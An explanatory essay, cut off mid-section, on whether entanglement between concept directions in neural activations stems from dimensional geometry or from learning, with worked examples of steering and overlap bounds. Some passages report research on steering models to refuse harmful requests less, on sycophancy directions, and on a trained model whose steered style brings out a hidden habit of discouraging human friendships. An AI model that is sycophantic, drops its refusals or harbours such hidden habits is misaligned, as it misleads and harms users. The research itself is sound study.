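# Is the entanglement of concepts in neural activations a product of high-dimensional geometry or of learning?

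## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Researchers often find patterns in those numbers that stand for particular concepts, such as a sentence being in French or a picture containing a dog. But the patterns tend to overlap, so a detector for one concept also responds to another, and trying to strengthen one concept shifts several others. Entanglement is the usual umbrella term for concepts that nobody can read or change separately.

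Researchers disagree about why concepts become entangled. Some say the cause is mathematical, because a network has to represent more concepts than its space has dimensions, so some concepts must overlap. Others attribute the entanglement to learning, either from training data in which concepts such as softness and kindness go together, or through the accidents of a particular training run. The answer matters to engineers who want to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, or make the model more honest, without side effects. If entanglement is mathematically necessary, no training method could reduce those side effects below a certain level.

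### Concepts as directions

Each unit, or neuron, in a layer outputs one number. For a given input, the outputs of a layer with d units define a point in a d-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. If a layer has three units and they output 0.2, −1.1 and 0.7, the input corresponds to the point (0.2, −1.1, 0.7) in three-dimensional space. The layers of a large language model have thousands of units, but the algebra is the same.

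*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". Much research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. An activation vector h is then roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight α gives the strength of one concept in the current input. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, so any argument about concept directions has the same limit.

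One common way to find a concept direction is to subtract averages. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, uses truthfulness as an example. The direction is the average vector for several true statements minus the average for similar but false ones. Another common way is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts from a weighted sum of a layer's units whether the concept is present. A probe for French, trained on activations from French and English sentences, has one weight per unit, and that list of weights is a direction.

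The standard measure of overlap between two directions u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, cos θ = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they are opposite. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which lie 45 degrees apart, have a cosine of about 0.71.

Directions can also be used to steer a network, which means adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. In an example from Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, moving a model's vector for "winter" along the direction from "ugly" to "beautiful" should make the model more likely to call winter beautiful. If the model also becomes more likely to call winter kind, that extra change is spillover. Steering is "never perfectly targeted", according to *Look Before You Steer* (2026). *SteeringSafety*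 (2025), a benchmark for such side effects, calls the side effects themselves "entanglement".

Unlike probes and averages, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to name the concept beforehand. It is a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, usually with several times as many entries as the layer has units. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and heavy use of the dictionary, so each input activates only a few directions. One entry in Goodfire's examples responds to the word "correlation" and closely related statistical terms.

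### Superposition

A dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions makes sense only if the network itself represents more concepts than dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal. This is called superposition.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using colour. A network with only two dimensions can represent three primary colours by putting red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). These are three arrows spaced evenly around a circle, with a cosine of −1/2 between any two. When the input is pure red, projecting the network's activation onto each arrow gives 1 for red, as it should, but −1/2 for green and blue, though neither is present. This false signal is called interference. The ReLU function, a common component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero,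 so it removes the interference completely in this example.

The scheme does less well with mixtures. When red and green are both at full strength, each reads as 1/2 instead of 1. When all three primaries can be mixed, some colours become indistinguishable. For example, a dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that each point stands for only one colour if no colour uses more than two of the three primaries. But the network can then no longer represent white.

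Real concepts may meet this kind of condition, because most of them are absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) based their account in *Toy Models of Superposition* on this sparsity. If two concepts rarely appear together, their interference rarely matters, so a network can gain more from storing extra concepts than it loses to occasional interference.

The idea is older than that paper. Elhage and colleagues trace it to work by Arora and others on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, in which the vector for an ambiguous word might be a sum of vectors for its separate senses. The vector for "tie", for instance, might combine one for the item of clothing and one for a drawn match. Researchers who examined single neurons also kept finding "polysemantic" ones, which respond to several unrelated things, and superposition offered an explanation. The mathematics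 is closely related to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, and neuroscientists had long discussed codes that spread each item over many cells. Elhage and colleagues added a direct demonstration in small artificial networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

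### The argument from geometry

With these terms in place, the claim that entanglement is a matter of geometry takes five lines.

1. A network represents more concepts than its activation space has dimensions.
2. That many vectors cannot all be orthogonal.
3. So concept directions overlap.
4. Where directions overlap, a change to one concept spills into others.
5. So entanglement is a fact of geometry and not something that a particular model learned.

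Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, give perhaps the clearest statement of most of this. They imagine representing three independently varying concepts in a plane. At most two directions in a plane can be orthogonal, so intervening on one concept must affect another. They call this overlap "a fundamental geometric constraint" rather than noise. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, likewise write that when features compete for the same directions, "modifying one inevitably perturbs others".

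The premise that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions is empirical, and it is less secure than the mathematics. Barez and colleagues deny that networks have to do this. They attribute superposition to "architectural permissiveness", meaning that ordinary designs do nothing to prevent it. The mathematical part is a theorem that at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. It holds for every choice of inner product (the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number), even though that choice determines which vectors count as orthogonal. Any set of up to d linearly independent directions is orthogonal under some inner product, but no inner product makes more than d directions orthogonal.

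A short calculation shows how overlap leads to spillover. If u and v are concept directions of length 1, steering by adding αu to the activation h changes the readout for v from v·h to v·h + α(u·v). The shift is α cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and v. With a cosine of 0.1, steering with α = 5 shifts the readout for v by 0.5. This holds for a linear readout at that layer. Whether the network's behaviour also changes depends on the later layers, which may filter out a small shift as the ReLU filtered out the false green and blue.

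The argument's weak point is its conclusion. Counting dimensions proves that some directions overlap, but not which ones, nor that they overlap by much. A network with d dimensions and d + 1 concepts could give d − 1 of the concepts an axis each, orthogonal to everything else, and put the last two at opposite ends of the remaining axis. Even a much larger surplus of concepts doesn't force large overlaps, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. If a language model's directions for kind–cruel and soft–hard turn out to overlap strongly, the theorem allows for that overlap but doesn't explain it.

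### Two senses of "geometric"

Part of the claim's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "geometric". A fact about concept directions may be geometric in the sense that it would hold for any set of that many vectors in that many dimensions. Or it may be geometric in the sense that angles and distances describe it, which is true of every fact about a set of vectors, however they got their positions. For example, the fact that Lyon is nearer to Geneva than to Warsaw is geometric in the second sense, but it doesn't follow from the geometry of a sphere.

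The claim depends on the first sense, because only what follows from the number of dimensions would hold regardless of what the model had learned. The counting argument uses only the number of concepts and the number of dimensions. If the labels were shuffled, so that the vector for "kind" now stood for "French", neither number would change, and neither would anything that follows from them. Any tendency for related concepts to overlap more than unrelated ones must therefore come from something other than these two numbers.

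Writers on the subject often use "geometry" in the descriptive sense. Goodfire uses "neural geometry" for findings such as the circle that the months of the year form inside language models. It attributes the circle to training data, in which neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, so that geometry is a product of learning. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) study the removal of concepts from image generators. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, they attribute the failures of existing methods to "the geometry of concept representations". A few pages later they write that the models' training mechanisms make entanglement inevitable. For example, words like "jockey" and "racetrack" can produce a horse that the prompt never mentions, and horses and donkeys share much of their context. These statements are consistent if "geometry" means that regions of activation space overlap.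 A reader who took it to mean a consequence of dimension would get the cause wrong.

Kozlowski and colleagues state the rival view most directly, suggesting that semantic features may be entangled because the corresponding attributes are correlated in language and thought, "not out of an accident of superposition." Ivanov and colleagues allow for both explanations. They distinguish incidental interference, where a network packs unrelated concepts together to save space, from structural interference, where concepts such as the days of the week share dimensions because their relationship matters.

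### Four possible sources of overlap

The choice between geometry and learning is therefore a poor way to divide the possibilities. Learned overlap also has a geometry, and an untrained network may have more overlap than its dimensions require, even though none of it was learned. The word "learning" also covers both what the data contain and what one training run happened to make of them. It is better to distinguish four sources of overlap.

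If the overlap has a dimensional source, any set of that many vectors in the same number of dimensions would show it, whatever the network. Retraining cannot remove it if the layer's width and the number of concepts stay the same. An engineer would have to widen the layer or have the network represent fewer concepts. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) says such contamination "cannot be nullified in a bottlenecked model" and proposes a sparse autoencoder as a workaround, since a larger dictionary has room to keep concepts apart. That may help with reading the concepts, but the original network still computes in the narrow space.

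Overlap has an architectural source when the network's design produces it before any training. For example, if a layer's units never output negative numbers, the cosine between any two of its activation vectors cannot fall below zero, whether the weights are random or trained. Better data would not remove this kind of overlap without a change to the design.

If the overlap comes from the data, it reflects which concepts occur together in training. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that interference between correlated concepts can be useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so a network can treat the presence of one as partial evidence for the other. Removing this overlap would mean changing which concepts occur together in the data, and the network might perform worse as a result. Kozlowski and colleagues cite an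 old argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that orthogonal representations of related things would lose the automatic generalisation that makes shared representations attractive.

The fourth possible source is training, where the overlap depends on the objective, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or the random seed of a particular run. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image generator in which the neurons that change hair colour also change the foliage in the background. Nothing about hair and foliage requires them to share neurons. This source offers the most hope of removing the overlap, because a different way of training could produce a network with less of it from the same design and data. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries this by adding a term to the training objective that encourages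 regular internal patterns.

The overlap between two concept directions can have more than one source. Ivanov and colleagues give marine biology and abstract algebra as an example of incidental interference. A shortage of dimensions creates the pressure to share, and these two subjects can share with little harm because they almost never appear together in the data. Researchers can't tell from a measured cosine alone what produced it, so they need controls that remove one supposed cause, for instance by replacing concept directions with random vectors or trained weights with random ones.

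## Four different things called entanglement

A control can test only a specific quantity, and researchers use "entanglement" for at least four. It can mean that two concept directions overlap, that a single unit responds to several concepts, that the activations for two concepts fall in the same region of the space, or that changing one concept changes another (spillover). A network can have a lot of one kind and none of another, so step 4 of the argument from geometry, which goes from overlapping directions to spillover, needs its own evidence.

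### Directions, units and regions

The overlap between two directions is their cosine, which depends on the layer where researchers measure it. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a method for steering several attributes of a language model at once, compares the same pairs of attributes across layers. A pair can be nearly orthogonal in one layer and strongly opposed in another, so interpreting a cosine requires knowing its layer.

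For single units, the measure is the number of concepts each unit responds to. In the linear picture, a unit responds to a concept if the concept's direction has a nonzero entry for that unit. (In real networks almost no entry is exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold.) Suppose a layer with two units represents one concept along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). The cosine between these directions is 0, but both units respond to both concepts. Rotating the space by 45 degrees would give each concept its own unit without changing the angle between the directions. Directions can't overlap if each unit responds to at most one concept, because they then have no nonzero entries in common and every dot product between them is zero.

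A concept's region is the set of points that a layer reaches on inputs containing the concept, weighted by how often it reaches them. Two regions overlap to the extent that they share probability. A photograph of a jockey on a horse produces a point in both the jockey region and the horse region, even if the two concepts' directions are orthogonal. Regions can also be separate when directions coincide. If a layer put every "warm" input near (1, 0) and every "hot" input near (3, 0), the cosine between the two points would be 1, but a threshold at 2 on the first coordinate would separate the concepts perfectly. Region overlap matters most for erasing concepts, because an edit that moves every point in one region also moves the points it shares with another.

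### Measuring spillover

Spillover, unlike the other three, requires an intervention. Researchers steer or erase one concept and record what happens to the readout or behaviour for another. *SteeringSafety* measures it in behaviour, with this formula:

Entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

Here n is the number of tests of behaviours that the steering did not target, yᵢ is the model's score on test i before steering, and y′ᵢ is its score afterwards. The measure is the root mean square change in these scores. If three scores change by +3, −4 and 0 percentage points, the result is √(25/3), or about 2.9 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling and gives large changes extra weight.

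The benchmark groups 18 datasets into nine areas, including refusal of harmful requests, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, and moral and political judgement. Its creators steered three small language models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They compared five steering methods, some of which remove the activations' component along a direction instead of adding a vector. In the standard setting, they discarded any intervention that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

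Side effects varied greatly by area. Suppressing refusals changed social behaviours by a root-mean-square average of 12.9 points, but reasoning by only 0.9. Steering against hallucination changed moral judgements by 6.9 points and shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

Most of this change was for the worse. Of 990 measured changes in untargeted behaviours, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes were about half of the total by number but 84.3% of the squared change, because they tended to be larger. (In the example with +3 and −4, where a fall is harmful, the harmful share is 16/25, or 64%.) The calculation leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm. The high share isn't evidence for any particular source of entanglement, because developers train models to do well on many of these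 behaviours, so even an arbitrary disturbance would probably do more harm than good.

Spillover also depends on the steering method. Of two methods for reducing unsupported claims in Llama-3.1-8B, one made the model contradict user-supplied text less often and the other made it do so more often. Both methods targeted the same behaviour in the same model, so the difference must come from the vectors or how the methods applied them, not from how the model relates the two behaviours. *SteeringSafety* suggests superposition as an explanation for its results but calls this a "candidate hypothesis", and the benchmark has no test that isolates it.

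### Reading overlapping directions separately

The earlier calculation of spillover used the dot product of the activation with the concept's own direction as the readout. Other readouts are possible, and a two-dimensional example shows how much the choice matters.

Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.3, 0.954), which both have length 1 and have a cosine of 0.3. Suppose an input contains the concept for u at strength 2 and the concept for v at strength 1, so the activation is h = 2u + v = (2.3, 0.954). The naive readout for v is v·h = 1.6 instead of 1, because u contributes 0.6. Steering by adding au raises this readout by a further 0.3a.

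If the readout vector is instead v\* = (0, 1.048), its dot product with v is 1 and its dot product with u is 0. It therefore gives the correct value of 1 for this input, even after the engineer adds any multiple of u. The matching readout vector for the other concept is u\* = (1, −0.314), which gives 1 for u and 0 for v. Mathematicians call u\* and v\* the dual basis of u and v. The directions u and v overlap as much as before, but adding a multiple of one no longer changes the readout for the other.

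A dual basis exists for any set of directions that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. As the directions get closer, the readouts become less precise, because the readout vectors get longer and amplify noise in the activations in proportion to their length. With two concepts, each readout vector has length 1.05 when the cosine between the directions is 0.3, 2.3 when it is 0.9, and 7.1 when it is 0.99. When concepts outnumber dimensions, no dual basis can cover them all, just as no readout could separate every mixture of the three primary colours in two dimensions. An engineer who cares about only ten concepts can still build readouts that separate those ten, as long as their directions are linearly independent, though other concepts may interfere.

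The example also shows why a reported cosine should come with the method used as well as the layer. A difference of averages, taken over examples that balance the other concept, estimates v. A linear probe that accurately predicts the concept's strength estimates v\*. The cosine between u and v is +0.3, but the cosine between u\* and v\* is −0.3. Two teams studying the same two concepts in the same layer could therefore correctly report cosines of opposite sign.

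### Does less overlap mean less spillover?

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) analyse interventions using a general form of the naive readout. Let D be a matrix whose columns are concept directions of length 1, and let z list the strengths of the concepts. The activation is Dz and the naive readout is DᵀDz. The off-diagonal entries of DᵀD are the cosines between concept directions. Changing the strength of concept j by δ therefore disturbs the other readouts by a total squared amount of δ² Σ cos²θⱼₖ, where the sum runs over all the other concepts k. Miller and colleagues prove that this quantity, together with the interference present before the intervention, limits the average error in the model's output.

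Their theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that with non-orthogonal directions, interventions "inevitably spill over to others". It is an upper bound, so it shows that small overlaps keep spillover small, but not that large overlaps make it large. It also assumes the naive readout, while the later layers of a real network may have learned a readout closer to a dual one.

Their experiment gives more direct support. Miller and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions and trained it further with a penalty on overlap. They then inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B and adapted the model around it. In mathematical word problems, they swapped the direction for one first name with the direction for another, over 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The model used the new name 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with no penalty, and its accuracy on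 the problems stayed about the same. Stable accuracy is a fairly easy test of whether an edit stayed local, because a person's name doesn't affect the arithmetic. Two other measures, which compared the text and the active directions before and after the swap, gave mixed results. They showed fewer side effects with the strongest penalty than with none, but more with the two weaker penalties.

A large overlap can also come with a modest side effect. In *PERSONA* (2026), which steers personality traits by adding and combining vectors, the directions for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine similarity of 0.601. Steering towards nervousness raised carelessness only 18% as much as it raised nervousness, while the naive readout would predict about 60%. The comparison is rough, because scores for behaviour needn't rise in proportion to a readout inside the model. But it shows that nobody can convert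 a cosine into an amount of spillover without knowing how the rest of the network responds.

Overlap between steering vectors can be useful. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) forced all its trait directions to be orthogonal, the overlap fell, but steering became substantially less effective. The paper's explanation is that some traits rely on shared meaning, and removing the shared part pushes activations away from those the model normally produces. Its final method separates only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

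### Spillover without overlap

Orthogonal vectors can also have the same effect on a network's output. Suppose the later layers use only the first of two units. Adding (1, 1) then changes the output in exactly the same way as adding (1, −1), because the two vectors differ only in the second unit.

Something like this happens in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model with 2,048 dimensions in each layer. One steering vector, added at layer 8, makes the model answer an ordinary question in code. An automated search looked for more vectors, each orthogonal to all the previous ones, that would produce the same activations at layer 16. About 800 of them made the model write code.

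All of these vectors might contain a little of one true "code" direction, but geometry limits how much. The squared cosines between a set of mutually orthogonal vectors and any single direction add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share the direction equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, with it. The vectors from the search make up for this by being longer, at about 20 units against 7 for the original, and the ones tested at length 7 stopped working.

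Averages of the vectors fit this account less well. The average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal, with no code. If a shared component were responsible, the average should steer as well as its members do, because averaging should preserve that component and shrink everything else. Averages did work after they were rescaled to make up for the length they had lost. A shared direction may therefore be part of the explanation, but the network's response isn't simply proportional to it.

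*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect many vectors with the same effect. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector v on the output is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each unit. If a nonzero vector v₀ has no effect (Jv₀ = 0), then v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Infinitely many vectors then fit the same behaviour, and the concept's vector is "non-identifiable", meaning that observing the behaviour can't reveal which of them the network uses. However, the Jacobian changes from one input to the next, so v + v₀ is equivalent to v on every input only if v₀ has no effect on any of them.

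In their main experiment, they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness. They then added a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to each steering vector and scored the new outputs. Averaged over the traits, the scores differed by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

This is weaker evidence than the 800 code vectors because it compares v with v plus an orthogonal vector, so v is still present and can produce the effect. The added vectors also had effects of their own. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made them as long as v, they changed the model's raw output scores by between 54% and 105% as much as the original steering had. Still, the result shows that behavioural tests are consistent with a range of directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors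 in Language Models*, found the same without adding random vectors. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced steering vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well.

All these cases concern one behaviour with many directions. The more important case for step 4 is two different behaviours whose directions don't overlap, which *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested directly. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Without steering, the trained model showed neither habit. When the researchers steered it towards the rubber-duck style, it discouraged friendships in up to 70% of responses. The same kind of steering brought out no second habit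 in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

They then removed the overlap by finding the direction for discouraging friendships at each layer and subtracting the rubber-duck vector's component along it, which left the two orthogonal. Steering with the new vector still made the model discourage friendships in up to 60% of responses. The rates reached 70% for a character fond of owls and acacia trees, and 80% for an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. These are the highest rates across the layers and steering strengths tested, so typical rates were lower. Hahm and colleagues conclude that linear overlap between the extracted directions can't fully explain the effect, and they leave the mechanism open. Perhaps the style activates the character in later layers, and this in turn produces the character's other habit. Or the subtraction may have missed part of the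 second behaviour, since a behaviour can have more than one direction.

So overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for spillover. Step 4 also needs a premise about how later layers read the activations, which depends on the particular trained network. Gao and colleagues, who otherwise defend the argument from geometry, make a related point about steering a single concept. Two steering vectors at the same angle to the ideal direction can have different effects on the same input, because the part of each vector outside the ideal direction may contain concepts that help or hinder the target.

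### Correlation and disentanglement

Entanglement is easy to confuse with correlation between concepts. Two concepts are correlated if their strengths rise and fall together across inputs, which is a property of the world or a dataset and doesn't depend on the network. Horses and saddles often appear together in photographs, but a network could give them orthogonal directions and separate readouts, so that adding the saddle vector would not change the horse readout. Concepts can also have overlapping directions without being correlated, like the three that Gao and colleagues place in a plane.

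Correlation in the examples can, however, make the measured overlap misleading. The cosine between u and v is 0.3. Suppose a researcher estimates v by a difference of averages, but u is stronger by 0.5 on average in the examples with v than in those without it. The estimate is then v + 0.5u, or (0.8, 0.954), and its cosine with u is 0.64. More than half of the apparent overlap comes from the choice of examples. Balancing the examples so that u is equally strong with and without v would remove the error.

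Warmth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are a real example. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plots a model's activations along the directions for the two traits. Almost no examples fall in the area for warm but not sycophantic responses, even after the two directions are made orthogonal. The paper suggests that some examples meant to show only one trait actually show both. If so, the plot is weak evidence about whether the model itself could keep the traits apart.

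Machine learning theory also has an established notion of a "disentangled representation", based on the separate factors that generate the data, such as the position, size and colour of an object in an image. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate, or small block of coordinates, that changes when, and only when, that factor changes. Disentanglement in this sense is not simply the absence of any of the four kinds of entanglement. The main difficulty is recovering the true factors from data alone. Miller and colleagues note that many different sets of factors can fit the same observations, and that extra information, such as data from interventions, can narrow them down to one.

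This standard is stricter than orthogonality. Concepts along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but each coordinate mixes the two, so the representation isn't disentangled. The standard also rules out superposition, since a layer with d units has only d coordinates. A network with more concepts than dimensions therefore fails the test, however much or little its concepts interfere.

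## What high-dimensional geometry alone implies

To attribute an overlap to learning, we first need to know how much overlap there would be if meaning, data and training played no part. Random directions are the natural model for this. Suppose a layer has d dimensions, and each concept has a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point in any direction.

### Overlap between random directions

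Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angle between two of these vectors, u and v, so we can assume u lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then v's first coordinate, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the cosine averages 0. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

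The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a root-mean-square size of 1/√d. In three dimensions this is 0.58, so random directions often overlap strongly. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, it is 1/64, or about 0.016. The distribution of cosines is then close to a bell curve, so about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

This is a case of concentration of measure, the tendency of a quantity that depends on many independent coordinates to stay close to its average. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, traces the idea to work by Milman in 1971 and, before that, by Lévy. Levin takes near-orthogonality to establish "representational independence as a default", which is nearly the opposite of what the argument from geometry concludes. Both views rest on the same mathematical fact, that random directions are almost always nearly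 but not exactly orthogonal. They differ on how small an overlap must be to do no harm.

Large overlaps between random directions are extremely rare. The probability that a cosine exceeds t in size is at most 2e^(−dt²/2), a standard bound that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use in their proofs. If u has N other vectors around it, its largest overlap should be near the value of t at which the expected number of larger ones falls to about one. Setting Ne^(−dt²/2) = 1 gives

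t ≈ √(2 ln N / d).

With d = 4,096 and a million other vectors, t is about 0.08. The largest overlap between any two vectors in the set is greater, roughly 2√(ln N / d), or 0.12, because a million vectors form about 500 billion pairs.

The number of concepts makes little difference, because only its logarithm enters the formula. With a trillion other vectors instead of a million, u's largest overlap rises from 0.08 to 0.12. The model's width makes more difference. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model, u's largest overlap with a million other vectors would be 0.19.

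Suppose a researcher picks two concepts in advance, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, and finds a cosine of 0.3 between them in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. That is 19 standard deviations from zero, and two random directions would overlap this much with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰. Even among a million random directions, the largest overlap between any two would be only about 0.12, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain an overlap of 0.3.

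Random overlap predicts a small disturbance across many concepts. If an engineer adds one unit of u to an activation, the naive readout (the dot product with a concept's own direction) for each other concept typically shifts by 0.016. Over a million concepts, the squares of these shifts add up to about N/d, or 244, while the square of the intended change is 1. The argument from geometry is strongest here, because the total is large even though each shift is small. Still, a later layer that filtered out any readout below about 0.12 would remove nearly all of the disturbance, though it would also weaken real signals a little.

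### How many directions fit

The best-known theorem behind these numbers is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. For any N points in a space of any dimension, some linear map takes them into a space with a number of dimensions proportional to (ln N)/ε² and changes no distance between two points by more than a fraction ε. A random map works with high probability.

The lemma implies that N nearly orthogonal directions can fit in far fewer than N dimensions. An N-dimensional space has N perpendicular axes, and the points at distance 1 from the origin along any two of them are √2 apart. The lemma provides a map into far fewer dimensions that nearly preserves the distances of these N points from each other and from the origin, so it also nearly preserves the right angles between their directions.

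Garg and colleagues give a direct proof. They fill each vector with random entries of +1/√d or −1/√d and add up the probabilities that each pair overlaps by more than a tolerance μ. The total is below 1 if the number of vectors, N, is less than e^(dμ²/4), so there must be an arrangement in which every pair stays within the tolerance. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees room for about 28,000 directions with no pairwise cosine above 0.1, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ with none above 0.2.

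These numbers bear out the earlier point that a surplus of concepts doesn't force large overlaps.

### The overlap that no arrangement can avoid

The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in a paper on correlations between signals, gives a minimum. For N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with N greater than d, at least one pair has a cosine whose size is no smaller than

√[ (N − d) / (d(N − 1)) ].

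The three colour arrows from the earlier example meet this bound exactly. With N = 3 and d = 2, the bound is 1/2, so no arrangement of three directions in a plane has a smaller worst overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), derives the bound from the average overlap. The argument can be put in terms of how the vectors spread out. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the N unit vectors x. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the shares of the vectors' total squared length along d perpendicular axes, so they add up to 1. The mean squared cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, equals the trace of C², which is Σλ². This sum is at least 1/d, its value when all the eigenvalues are equal. Removing the N self-pairs, each with a cosine of 1, leaves a mean squared cosine of at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). The largest squared cosine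 can't be smaller than the mean, which proves the bound.

For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0156. It never exceeds 1/√d, which is also 0.0156 to four decimal places, however many concepts there are. (For very large N, other theorems force somewhat more. For example, all the overlaps can equal the Welch minimum only if N is at most d(d + 1)/2, or about 8.4 million here.)

The proof limits only the average overlap, which a network can spread over all pairs or concentrate in a few. With d + 1 concepts, for instance, every pair could have a cosine of size 1/d, or two concepts could point in opposite directions along one axis while all other pairs are perpendicular. Some pairs can overlap completely even when the average is at its minimum. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives an example in which a network uses the same d perpendicular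 axes several times over. The average squared overlap then equals the Welch minimum, but each concept shares its direction with at least one other, and no readout can distinguish concepts that share a direction.

### Effective dimension

All of these figures for random vectors assume that the directions spread evenly over the whole space. If they cluster, the number of units exaggerates how much room they have. The usual correction is the effective dimension,

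d_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

*Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) uses the measure to compare models of speakers' voices and explains it as the number of equally important perpendicular directions that would give the same pattern of variation. The effective dimension is d if all the λs are equal and 1 if a single axis accounts for all the variation.

For vectors of length 1, the λs add up to 1, and the mean squared cosine is Σλ², as in the proof of the Welch bound. The mean squared overlap is therefore exactly 1/d_eff. (This again counts self-pairs, which make little difference when the vectors greatly outnumber the effective dimensions.)

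Concentrating squared length along one axis can greatly reduce the effective dimension. Suppose every vector in a 4,096-dimensional layer has length 1, with the same component of 0.71 along one axis and random components along the rest. That axis carries half of the total squared length, so Σλ² is about 1/4 and the effective dimension is about 4. Any two vectors then have a cosine of about 0.5, even if they represent unrelated things.

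The formula also gives the concentration at which a given overlap would be typical. A cosine of 0.3 is typical of vectors with an effective dimension of about 11. The cosine of 0.601 that *PERSONA* reported between "nervous" and "careless" would be typical only with an effective dimension of about 3.

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) notes that activations in language models are unevenly spread. But the effective dimension of raw activations can be the wrong number for judging concept directions. In the example above, subtracting the average vector removes the shared component, and the effective dimension returns to almost 4,096. The voice study subtracts the average before it calculates the effective dimension. Computing a concept direction as a difference of averages also removes any component that all the activations share. The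 formula for overlap holds only if the effective dimension is calculated from the same vectors whose cosines the researcher is measuring, without any further subtraction.

The theorem shows what follows from a low effective dimension, but not why a layer has one. A layer with 4,096 units could have any effective dimension from 1 to 4,096. If concepts overlap because their vectors are concentrated in a few dimensions, the overlap comes from whatever concentrated them, which could be the architecture, the data or the training run.

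### Liu, Liu and Gore's scaling law

The strongest evidence that real models follow the geometric prediction comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). The paper proposes that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls so regularly as models grow because wider models have less interference between the things they represent.

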